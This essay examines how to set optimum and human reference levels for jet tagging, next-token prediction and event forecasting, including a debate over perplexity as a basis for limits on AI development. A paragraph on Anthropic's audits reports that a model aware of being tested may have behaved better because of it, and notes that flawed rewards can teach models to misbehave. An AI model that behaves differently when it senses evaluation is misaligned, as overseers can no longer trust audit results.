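The optimum also assumes that the probabilities are known, whereas a real learner has to estimate them. For the original, truly random lamp, this is a minor problem. Someone who watches n trials and then forecasts the observed frequency has an expected Brier score of 0.16 + 0.16/n. That is 0.176 after 10 trials and 0.1616 after 100, compared with an optimum of 0.16.

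Complex tasks need far more data. Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, trained taggers to sort jets into ten classes and fitted their log loss with the formula

L(D) = L∞ + B / D^β,

where D is the number of training jets and L∞ is the loss that unlimited data would give. With all the available inputs, they found L∞ = 0.32, B = 5.79 and β = 0.22. The formula gives a loss of 0.60 for a million jets, 0.42 for 100 million and 0.36 for 10 billion. Halving the excess over 0.32 takes about 23 times as many jets (2^(1/0.22)).

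This floor, with a 68% interval from 0.29 to 0.34, is an extrapolation for one family of networks. It is therefore closer to an estimate of H_V(Y | X) for that family, and not necessarily the optimum. The floor also depends on the inputs. It was 0.74 when the taggers received only the momentum and direction of 40 particles per jet, and 0.33 when they also received the particles' types and tracks.

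Slow learning makes it hard to tell a shortage of data from a weakness in the model. Theisen and colleagues note that a model may be very unlikely to reach a known Bayes error if it has few training examples. They trained their networks on 60,000 images, so part of the gap they found may come from too little data rather than the networks' design. Researchers can test this by using a generator to make more data.

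Geuskens and colleagues did so for one tagger. It improved little when its training set grew from 1 million to 10 million jets of each kind, and they concluded that more data would not close the gap, which may be too strong. With the value of β that Vigl and colleagues found, ten times as much data removes only 40% of the excess loss, so even a tagger that would eventually reach its floor should improve only a little over that range. Testers need results from several training set sizes, spread over a wide range, to tell where a curve is heading.

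## Setting reference levels for text prediction

Developers begin by training a language model to predict text. At each point, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to write an answer key. Several continuations are usually plausible, so even an optimal predictor couldn't be certain which comes next, and nobody knows exactly how well it would score. The human level is also uncertain, because people rarely do this task.

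### From loss per token to bits per character

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given "I really like", and the tester looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for the other tokens and averages the negative natural logs of the probabilities to get the log loss, which researchers also call pretraining loss, cross-entropy or log-perplexity. If a model assigns "really", "like" and "chocolate" probabilities of 20%, 50% and 5%, its loss is (1.61 + 0.69 + 3.00) / 3 = 1.77 nats per token, and its perplexity is 5.8.

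Loss per token is only comparable between models that split text into the same tokens. Converting it to bits per character removes this dependence:

bits per character = (nats per token) / (0.693 × characters per token).

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) reports that the small open model OLMo 2 1B averages 4.79 characters per token on ordinary web text. At that average, a loss of 2.00 nats per token is 2.89 bits per token, or 0.60 bits per character.

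Suppose two models with different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) each compress a text of a million characters into 500,000 bits.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Characters per token | 5 | 4 |
| Tokens in the text | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| Bits per character | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 1.73 | 1.39 |
| Perplexity per token | 5.7 | 4.0 |

Model B looks much better, although the two predict the text equally well. The same problem affects real comparisons. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. The extra tokens lower the perplexity per token of Anthropic's models.

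The figure of 4.79 applies to one tokenizer on one kind of text, so it would be wrong for program code or German. Older papers often report perplexity per word, which has to be converted before it can be compared with perplexity per token. A perplexity of 12 per word is a loss of 2.48 nats per word. If the average word takes 1.3 tokens, that is 1.91 nats per token, or a perplexity of 6.8. The amount of preceding text also has to match, because predictors do better when they have seen more of a document.

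### How often people guess the next token

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models on random web text. In an online game, players guessed the most likely next token, saw the true one, then guessed the one after that. The 60 players were either staff and advisers of the AI safety group Redwood Research or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour.

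The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, was more accurate than every player. Luck probably inflated the highest of the 60 human scores, which would make the model's true lead over the best player larger than the measured one.

Practice made little difference. Seven players each guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. With 500 guesses, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the highest and lowest of seven equally good players would typically differ by about 5.5 points. The scores therefore give almost no evidence that some of these players were better than others. Five hours is very little practice compared with learning to play chess well, and perhaps someone who trained for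 a year would do better.

Two features of the test could have disadvantaged people. Players couldn't enter invisible tokens such as line breaks, so the researchers excluded those cases (6.3% of the total). Players also had no experience of how GPT-2's tokenizer splits words. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words (62% of the dataset), the gap between people and models shrank considerably. Unfamiliar tokens may explain this, but the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

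Some of the test text may have been in the GPT-Neo models' training data, but this is unlikely to explain the models' lead. On a related collection of text, the GPT-Neo models' accuracy was almost the same for passages they had trained on and passages they hadn't (48.1% and 48.3% for the smallest model).

Earlier studies had found similar human scores. Shlegeris and colleagues cite one in which 50 people's combined guesses at the next word in a podcast transcript were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2. In another, from 1997, eight people guessed missing words correctly 26% of the time, although they could also see the words that came after.

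### Estimating human perplexity from bets

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a predictor is. Suppose a model gives the right token a 60% probability in nine predictions and 0.1% in a tenth. It ranks the right token first 90% of the time, but its average loss is 1.15 nats. A model that always gives the right token 49% and another token 51% never ranks the right one first, yet its average loss is only 0.71 nats. Language models are trained to reduce loss, so Shlegeris and colleagues also tried to measure people's perplexity.

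Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, but people can judge how likely one token is compared with another. For example, a vocabulary might have only three tokens, "chocolate", "tea" and "music", with "chocolate" the true one. If someone considers "tea" twice as likely as "chocolate", and "music" exactly as likely as "chocolate", the three tokens' probabilities are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1. The person's probability for "chocolate" must then be 1 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 25%.

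With a real vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 comparisons for each prompt. The researchers therefore had a small version of GPT-2 suggest rivals, since only fairly likely tokens add much to the sum. If y is the true token, x a suggested one, r(x, y) the person's ratio between them and g(x) the probability that GPT-2 suggests x, then

human probability of y ≈ 1 / [average of r(x, y) / g(x)].

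Dividing by g(x) corrects for GPT-2 suggesting some tokens more often than others. The estimated loss is the average negative log of these probabilities over the prompts.

Participants saw up to 120 tokens of text and two candidates for the next token. They estimated the probability that a given candidate was the real one, choosing from 11 options between 1% and 99%. They knew the other candidate came from a language model, which could have distorted their answers. For example, someone who thought GPT-2's suggestions were indistinguishable from real text would do best to answer 50% every time. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied the reward for each outcome by the probability GPT-2 gave the correct candidate. Players then earn the most, on average, by reporting how likely one candidate is relative to the other as a continuation of the text, whatever they believe about GPT-2.

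The 54 participants could earn $15 for 120 rounds. Nineteen finished a set of 40 questions and 11 finished a set of 80, giving 1,640 comparisons. People again did worse than relatively small models such as GPT-2-large. The gap was much larger than 0.5 bits per token, the biggest error the researchers had found when they tested the method on models whose true loss they knew.

This estimate is much less reliable than the accuracy score, for several reasons:

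- It treats everyone as having the same probabilities, so the "human" is a mixture of people and not any actual person.
- It assumes that people respond to the reward in the best possible way, which Shlegeris and colleagues themselves call questionable.
- It rests on only 120 prompts, and loss varies a lot from token to token.
- With about ten suggestions per prompt, it tends to miss rare rivals that would add a lot to the sum, which makes people look better than they are. The test that found errors of up to 0.5 bits used about 40 suggestions, so the error could be larger here.
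- Nobody could give odds longer than 99 to 1, which makes people look worse. If all 50,000 rivals got those odds, the true token would end up with a probability of 0.2%, even for someone who was certain of it. The effect in the study was smaller, because GPT-2 mostly suggested likely tokens.

The researchers put three language models through the same procedure to make the comparison fairer, so the ranking is easier to trust than any particular number for human perplexity. Both experiments indicate that small models had already passed everyone tested at predicting web text. Neither used participants who were chosen for their skill at the task or trained at length, so the top human level could be higher, but it would have to be far above the scores in the first experiment to match GPT-3's.

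### Where a human perplexity of 12 came from

Some people had believed that humans predict text better than language models. A 2020 presentation by Omohundro put perplexity, where lower is better, at about 12 for humans and 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a 2017 paper by Shen and colleagues, who had not asked anyone to predict text.

Shen and co-authors had people rate sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"), and divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s. They calculated this score for sentences from several language models and fitted a cubic curve relating it to the models' perplexity. They then extended the curve to the score for human-written sentences, which gave a perplexity of 12. Their best model was a small network of a now long-obsolete kind, so they had to extend the curve far beyond the data, where a cubic fit is unreliable.

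The method also wrongly treats skill at writing as skill at predicting. A person can write perfectly human sentences without being able to guess what someone else will write next. The two perplexities in the presentation came from different collections of text as well, though Shlegeris and colleagues think this matters much less.

OpenAI once gave a human perplexity of 1 to 2 for LAMBADA, which tests whether a reader can use a broad context to predict a single word. OpenAI cited no source for this figure, and Shlegeris and colleagues suspect it was an educated guess. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't apply to ordinary text, because LAMBADA's words were chosen to be ones people can predict.

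### Shannon's guessing game

Another figure people cite, 0.7 bits per character, isn't a human score, and *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) helps explain why. For that paper, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter of a text until they got it right, using an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, and recorded how many guesses they needed.

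The numbers of guesses contain all the information in the text. An identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order could reconstruct every letter from them. The entropy of the text therefore can't exceed the entropy of these numbers. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, Shannon's bounds are

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy per character ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

If someone needs one guess for 80% of letters, two for 10%, three for 5% and four for 5%, the entropy is between 0.50 and 1.02 bits per character. Shannon got a range of 0.6 to 1.3 with 100 characters of preceding text.

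A figure of 0.7 is near the bottom of that range, so it describes how predictable English might be to an ideal reader rather than how well Shannon's subjects predicted it. The calculated lower bound also assumes that people always guess letters in order of their true probability. If they don't, they need more guesses, and the bound can end up above the true entropy.

A betting version from 1978, by Thomas Cover and Roger King, measures human loss more directly. Players divide their money among the 27 symbols, and the stake on the correct symbol pays 27 to 1. A player who always puts 40% on the right symbol multiplies their money by 27 × 0.4 = 10.8 each time. More generally,

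loss in bits per character = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂(final money / initial money),

where n is the number of symbols. For the player with 40%, this is 4.75 − 3.43 = 1.32 bits. Cover and King estimated the entropy of English at about 1.3 bits per character. Because people bet imperfectly, this is an upper bound on entropy, but it is a fair measure of how well the players predicted. Anyone who needs a human reference in bits per character should probably start with 1.3 and not 0.7, and should mention that it excludes capitals and punctuation.

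### Code length keeps falling with more context

A language model can play the same game on far more text. An efficient code gives each token a length of −log₂ of its predicted probability, so the average code length is the model's loss in bits. Expected log loss is never lower than the entropy, so a model's loss gives an upper bound on the entropy. It can't show that the entropy is as high as that bound, because a better model might achieve a lower loss.

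The bound applies only to text the model hasn't seen. A model that has memorised a page can predict it almost perfectly, regardless of how predictable a new page would be.

Scheibner and colleagues measured code length with four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For web text, they averaged over 30,000 passages of up to 4,096 tokens and converted the results to per-character values to compare the models. With 100 characters of context, the models' code lengths were within Shannon's bounds, although the models also had to predict capitals and punctuation.

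Shannon thought that entropy levelled off at around 100 characters of context. For web text, the models' code length was still falling at about 10,000 characters, so text from several pages back apparently still helps predict the next word. Wikipedia articles showed the same slow decline. For poetry, more context stopped helping much, and code lengths were considerably longer.

The plateau for poetry is better treated as a limit of current models than as the entropy of poetry. Scheibner and colleagues tested models on poems with at most 2,048 tokens of context, half as many as for web text, and note that the models' training data may explain differences between genres. A model trained on more poetry might find patterns that these models missed.

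For context beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models had almost exactly the same code length. This agreement doesn't show that they are close to the true entropy. They may agree because they have similar designs and learned from similar data, and the jet taggers in the earlier dispute also agreed with one another while falling far short of a known optimum. Three of the models were also well calibrated, in that their average uncertainty about matched their actual errors, but well-calibrated forecasts can still be far from optimal.

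Scheibner and colleagues also looked for the patterns without a model, by measuring how much one character reveals about another some distance away. In web text, this information falls by only about a quarter for every tenfold increase in distance, and this continues out to thousands of characters. In Wikipedia articles, it drops more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters. The paper considers several explanations. Words may depend directly on words many pages earlier. Alternatively, each text may have a hidden topic and style that the reader identifies more and more precisely. In that case, the uncertainty left once the topic and style were known exactly would have to be less than half a bit per character, because the code length shows no sign of levelling off above that. A third possibility is a nested structure like that of grammar, on a larger scale.

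Average uncertainty falls as the context grows. About half of the fall comes from some tokens becoming almost certain, and the rest comes from a slight improvement on all the others. One model that the researchers trained learned to use nearby text quickly but distant text slowly, so if training stops early, a model will overstate the entropy most at long range.

Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fit a decline in entropy per character proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of characters of context. If that decline continued indefinitely, the entropy would approach zero. The models' code length falls much more slowly at long range, though Scheibner and colleagues don't rule out zero as the eventual limit. Zero is currently the only reliable lower bound on the entropy of English. Any figure for the optimum needs to come with a context length and a type of text.

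### Scaling-law floors

Researchers have also estimated the optimum by extrapolating from models of different sizes. The best-known estimate comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a model called Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models and fitted their loss with

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The last two terms shrink to zero as the model and its training data grow without limit, leaving 1.69 nats per token. People often call this the entropy of text. At four to five characters per token, it comes to between 0.49 and 0.61 bits per character.

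The formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. None of the models came near the floor, so its estimated value depends on the curve keeping the same shape far beyond the data. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI showed how sensitive this estimate is by recovering most of the data from a graph and refitting the same type of formula.

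| | Original fit | Epoch AI's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Predicted room for improvement | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The two fits give losses for an actual model that differ by less than 2%, but one leaves over 50% more room for improvement than the other.

Even a perfect fit would only give the limit for one way of building models. Hoffmann and colleagues did not vary the general design, the tokenizer, the mix of text or the context length of about 2,000 tokens. A better design could go below the fitted floor, and so could a model that reads further back, if code length keeps falling with more context. As with the fitted floor for jet taggers, the optimum may be lower. Web pages even contain tokens that a computer could work out in principle but that no language model will predict, such as the checksum of a file printed earlier on the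 page.

A developer can still use a fitted floor to forecast the loss of a somewhat larger model of the same kind, as Hoffmann and colleagues intended. But the floor's last digit is far too uncertain to support a claim that a model is within a certain distance of perfect prediction.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

Text prediction became a policy matter in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety standards. According to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. These were base models, which hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning,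 the later stage in which models practise tasks and get rewards for success.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a 2026 model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% (e^−0.99, a geometric mean), and the 2026 model gave it 47%. All three losses are far below Chinchilla's floor of 1.69, but this doesn't mean that the models beat the entropy of text, because code is more predictable than prose and the tokens are different.

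Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. The post proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI could soon reach the 0.68 to 0.70 range. Cotra and Denain, writing for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. The remaining drop of 0.03 to 0.05 would take two to four months at the recent rate, or one and a half to two and a half years at the older rate.

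None of these figures marks a reference level:

- **The top human level is unknown,** because nobody has published a score for people on this code. The Redwood result for web text suggests that the models are ahead, but an engineer who knew the codebase well would at least do better than a stranger.
- **The optimum is unknown as well.** The unreleased model shows that it is at most 0.732, leaving sampling error aside, so the released GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, must be at least 0.029 above it.
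- **The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast about capabilities.** It has no known connection with human performance or with the entropy of code.

A plateau in loss is not necessarily a floor. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for a dip with the larger GPT-4.5. Someone looking at these losses in late 2025 could have concluded that the entropy of code was close to 0.9, but less than a year later the loss was 0.76.

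Part of the flat stretch may come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If the new tokens covered 5% more characters of code on average, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 with the old tokens, and the improvement on GPT-4 would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the whole curve's shape could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The 2024 tokenizer change couldn't by itself explain an acceleration that began in 2026.

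### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in early December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own losses and called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures and explains the arguments in detail.

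The main drawback of pretraining loss is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic compared OpenAI's losses with scores on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
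| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by 15.5 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

Even without reinforcement learning, an average over all tokens can hide a gain in ability. If one token in a thousand is a decisive step in an argument, and a model raises its probability for those tokens from 10% to 90%, its average loss falls by only (ln 9) / 1,000, or about 0.002 nats per token. Yet the model can now complete arguments it nearly always got wrong before.

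Anthropic's 0.279 does not show that it is closer to the optimum than OpenAI, at 0.761. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. To put a number on a common limit, the companies would have to run their models on the same text and report bits per character. According to Davidmanheim, OpenAI staff replied to the tokenizer objection that the adjustment is easy and that the company had not made a specific proposal.

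Kaplan also objects that a developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining or by adding other training goals. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so the developer would have no incentive to keep it low. By contrast, a developer that wanted to look worse on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. The commentator Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most plausible measures, at least for a company that isn't deliberately sabotaging its score.

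A limit on loss could also push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because flaws in the rewards can teach models to misbehave. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour in the audits.

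OpenAI's case for perplexity still has some merit. Perplexity summarises very broad ability in one number, it doesn't reach a maximum as ordinary benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It may also provide early signs of abilities that nobody has yet thought to test. Kaplan accepts much of this and proposes keeping loss as an early warning, alongside capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

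### Capability gains at fixed perplexity

The faster models improve without a lower loss, the less a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this rate of improvement from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. It predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for tokenizer differences.

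At the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so scores at fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). If the same ratio applied to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would roughly halve their rate of progress.

A common criticism of OpenAI's chart is that newer models do better on code because their developers train them on more of it. To test this, Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous documents, all written after the models' training data ended, and got similar results with each. This eases the concern about using code in general, but not about OpenAI's particular test set.

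Ivanov doubts that the 52% would hold under a cap, because companies would put more effort into whatever the cap didn't restrict. Anthropic's published losses suggest the figure could be much higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) have the same loss, but the later model scored 10.5 points higher, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend for the whole frontier at 16.6 points a year on its own, slightly different version of the index. Anthropic's models therefore improved about as fast as the frontier over those eight months, with no fall in pretraining loss. Companies learned to train models to reason at length during this period, and another advance of that kind could have the same effect under a cap.

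## Setting reference levels for event forecasting

Event forecasters give probabilities to questions such as "Will the central bank cut interest rates in June?" Anyone can watch the lamp from the earlier example for thousands of trials, but each real event is decided only once, and one outcome isn't enough to tell whether the true probability was 70% or 80%. Nobody can calculate the optimal score on a set of such questions, so researchers mostly compare forecasters with people and markets.

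### Why a Brier score of zero is the wrong target

To get a Brier score of zero, a forecaster has to say 0% or 100% on every question and never be wrong. If every event on a test has a true probability of 80%, the optimal forecaster always says 80% and expects a score of 0.16, which looks poor next to zero. A forecaster who always says 70% expects 0.17.

Treating zero as reachable also distorts comparisons. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) gave a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the paper calculated that superforecasters had achieved 68% of the possible improvement and GPT-4.5 60%. If the optimum on those questions were 0.06, the shares would be 89% and 78%.

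A Brier score has three components. Suppose a forecaster says 90% on 50 questions, of which 40 turn out "yes", and 20% on another 50, of which 10 turn out "yes". In the formulas, n is the number of questions, ō is the share of all events that happened, nₖ is the number of questions given probability fₖ, and oₖ is the share of those events that happened.

| Component | Formula | What it measures | Example |
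|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Σ (nₖ/n)(fₖ − oₖ)² | The gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened | 0.005 |
| Resolution | Σ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − ō)² | How well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | ō(1 − ō) | How mixed the outcomes are, whoever forecasts them | 0.25 |

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty = 0.005 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.165.

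This forecaster could remove the calibration error by saying 80% instead of 90%, which would lower the score to 0.16. Lowering it further requires more resolution, which takes more information or better use of it.

The uncertainty component is the score of a forecaster who knows how often "yes" is the answer overall but can't tell one question from another. The optimum is the uncertainty minus the highest resolution that the available information allows, and that resolution is unknown. Uncertainty also varies between tests, so raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. If only 10% of events on a test happen, a forecaster with no skill who says 10% every time scores about 0.09.

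### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose one forecaster always says 80%, another always says 70%, and the true probability is 80%. When an event happens, the first does better by 0.05. When it doesn't, the second does better by 0.15. The average difference is 0.01 in favour of the first, with a standard deviation of 0.08 per question. The difference reaches 1.96 standard errors at

n = (1.96 × 0.08 / 0.01)² ≈ 250 questions.

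Even then, the observed difference will fall below that threshold about half of the time by chance. Testers need about 500 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the two forecasters answered separate sets of questions, each would need about 3,200 to reach the same threshold of 1.96 standard errors, because differences between the questions would no longer cancel out.

With 50 questions, the worse of these two forecasters wins 19% of the time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a similar estimate that a noisy forecaster beats a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

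These numbers assume independent questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, once asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a new strain of mpox. If the disease spreads, many of the answers will be "yes", so the 15 outcomes provide much less evidence about skill than 15 unrelated ones. If questions come in groups of m and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number needed rises by a factor of

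1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, and the 250 questions become 750.

The correlation is usually unknown, so Metaculus proposed a rule of thumb for groups of N logically related questions. Each counts as log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1) of a question, so three related questions count as 1.5 in total and 15 count as 3.75. Metaculus acknowledges that the rule is somewhat arbitrary, but treating all questions as independent is almost certainly worse. When Metaculus applied weights to its 2024 tournament for AI systems, one system moved from 13th to 6th place, largely because three questions about geomagnetic storms had hurt its score.

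### The public, superforecasters and markets

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested two groups of people on the same 200 questions. The first was 500 members of the public, recruited online, who each spent an hour on 20 questions. The second was 39 superforecasters, who had nine days and could discuss the questions with one another from about halfway through. Each question got about 49 forecasts from the public and 8 from superforecasters. The public's median forecasts scored 0.121 and the superforecasters' scored 0.096.

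Both scores belong to groups, and a typical individual would do worse. For an average of forecasts, this is exact:

Brier score of the average forecast = average of the members' Brier scores − variance of their forecasts.

If three people say 60%, 70% and 95%, and the event happens, their scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.0025, which average 0.084. Their average forecast is 75%, which scores 0.0625. The person who said 95% did better than the average forecast on this question, but would have to keep doing so on other questions to beat it overall.

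A median has a similar advantage and is less sensitive to a single extreme forecast. Suppose eight people's forecasts differ from the true probabilities by independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each person then scores 0.010 above the optimum, and their median scores about 0.0017 above it. An individual would need errors with a standard deviation of 4 points to match the median. The advantage shrinks when people make the same mistakes. If half of the error variance is common to all eight, the median scores 0.006 above the optimum.

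An AI system that matches the superforecaster median has therefore probably passed most individual superforecasters. It may not have passed the best one, or a team that gives more weight to its best members, so matching the median doesn't show that it has reached the top human level. Many leading AI systems also combine forecasts from several models, in which case the comparison is between two groups.

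Prediction markets are another kind of group forecast. People trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas. This is evidence of good calibration, but it doesn't show that the prices are optimal.

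Superforecasters may be slightly better than markets. The evidence includes *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. On the day before the election, superforecasters' probabilities for 16 US Senate races scored 0.086 and prices on Polymarket, a large prediction market, scored 0.101. (Both figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided.) Iowa, Ohio and Michigan account for almost three-quarters of the gap. In all three, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. A single national swing could have produced all of these results, so this is much weaker evidence than 16 independent questions would be.

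### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is the main test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions, released every two weeks, are all about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. Half are "market" questions from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, for example whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are "dataset" questions, which software generates from regularly updated data. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual. For each dataset question, forecasters give probabilities for up to eight dates, between a week and ten years ahead.

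These are some of the first results, from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model at the time.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

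Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores a forecast by its squared distance from the latest market price, which means some of the market scores are not true Brier scores. A forecaster who matches the price exactly gets zero, so the usual optimum doesn't apply to unresolved questions.

The superforecasters answered questions only in July 2024, and later models have answered different ones. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formulas:

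adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty,

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average adjusted score)).

For a market question, the difficulty is the market's Brier score. If the price was 90% and the event didn't happen, the difficulty is 0.81. A forecaster who said 80% would score 0.64, which is poor in absolute terms but 0.17 better than the market. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together, based on which forecasters answered which questions.

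The Brier Index replaced the Brier score on the leaderboard in March 2026. It gives 50 to someone who always says 50% and 100 to someone who is always certain and right. A perfect forecaster of events with an 80% chance would get only 60 before any adjustment for difficulty.

### Have AI systems reached parity with superforecasters?

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that AI models had probably matched superforecasters on the benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. A test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave p = 0.41. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On dataset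 questions alone, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

Parity came earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute had expected. Its *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* projected it for May 2027 with a straight-line trend, giving a 95% interval from April 2026 to May 2028. A straight-line trend in Brier scores gave March 2027, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

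A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equal, because a small sample can produce one even when they differ. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that the superforecasters beat the market price by 0.017 on 57 resolved market questions and that Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 on a different set. Judging by the published intervals, the true difference could be anything from 0.02 in the superforecasters' favour to 0.03 in Cassi's. The superforecasters' lead over the general public on market questions in 2024 was only 0.015, so the data can't distinguish parity on these questions from a gap of that size.

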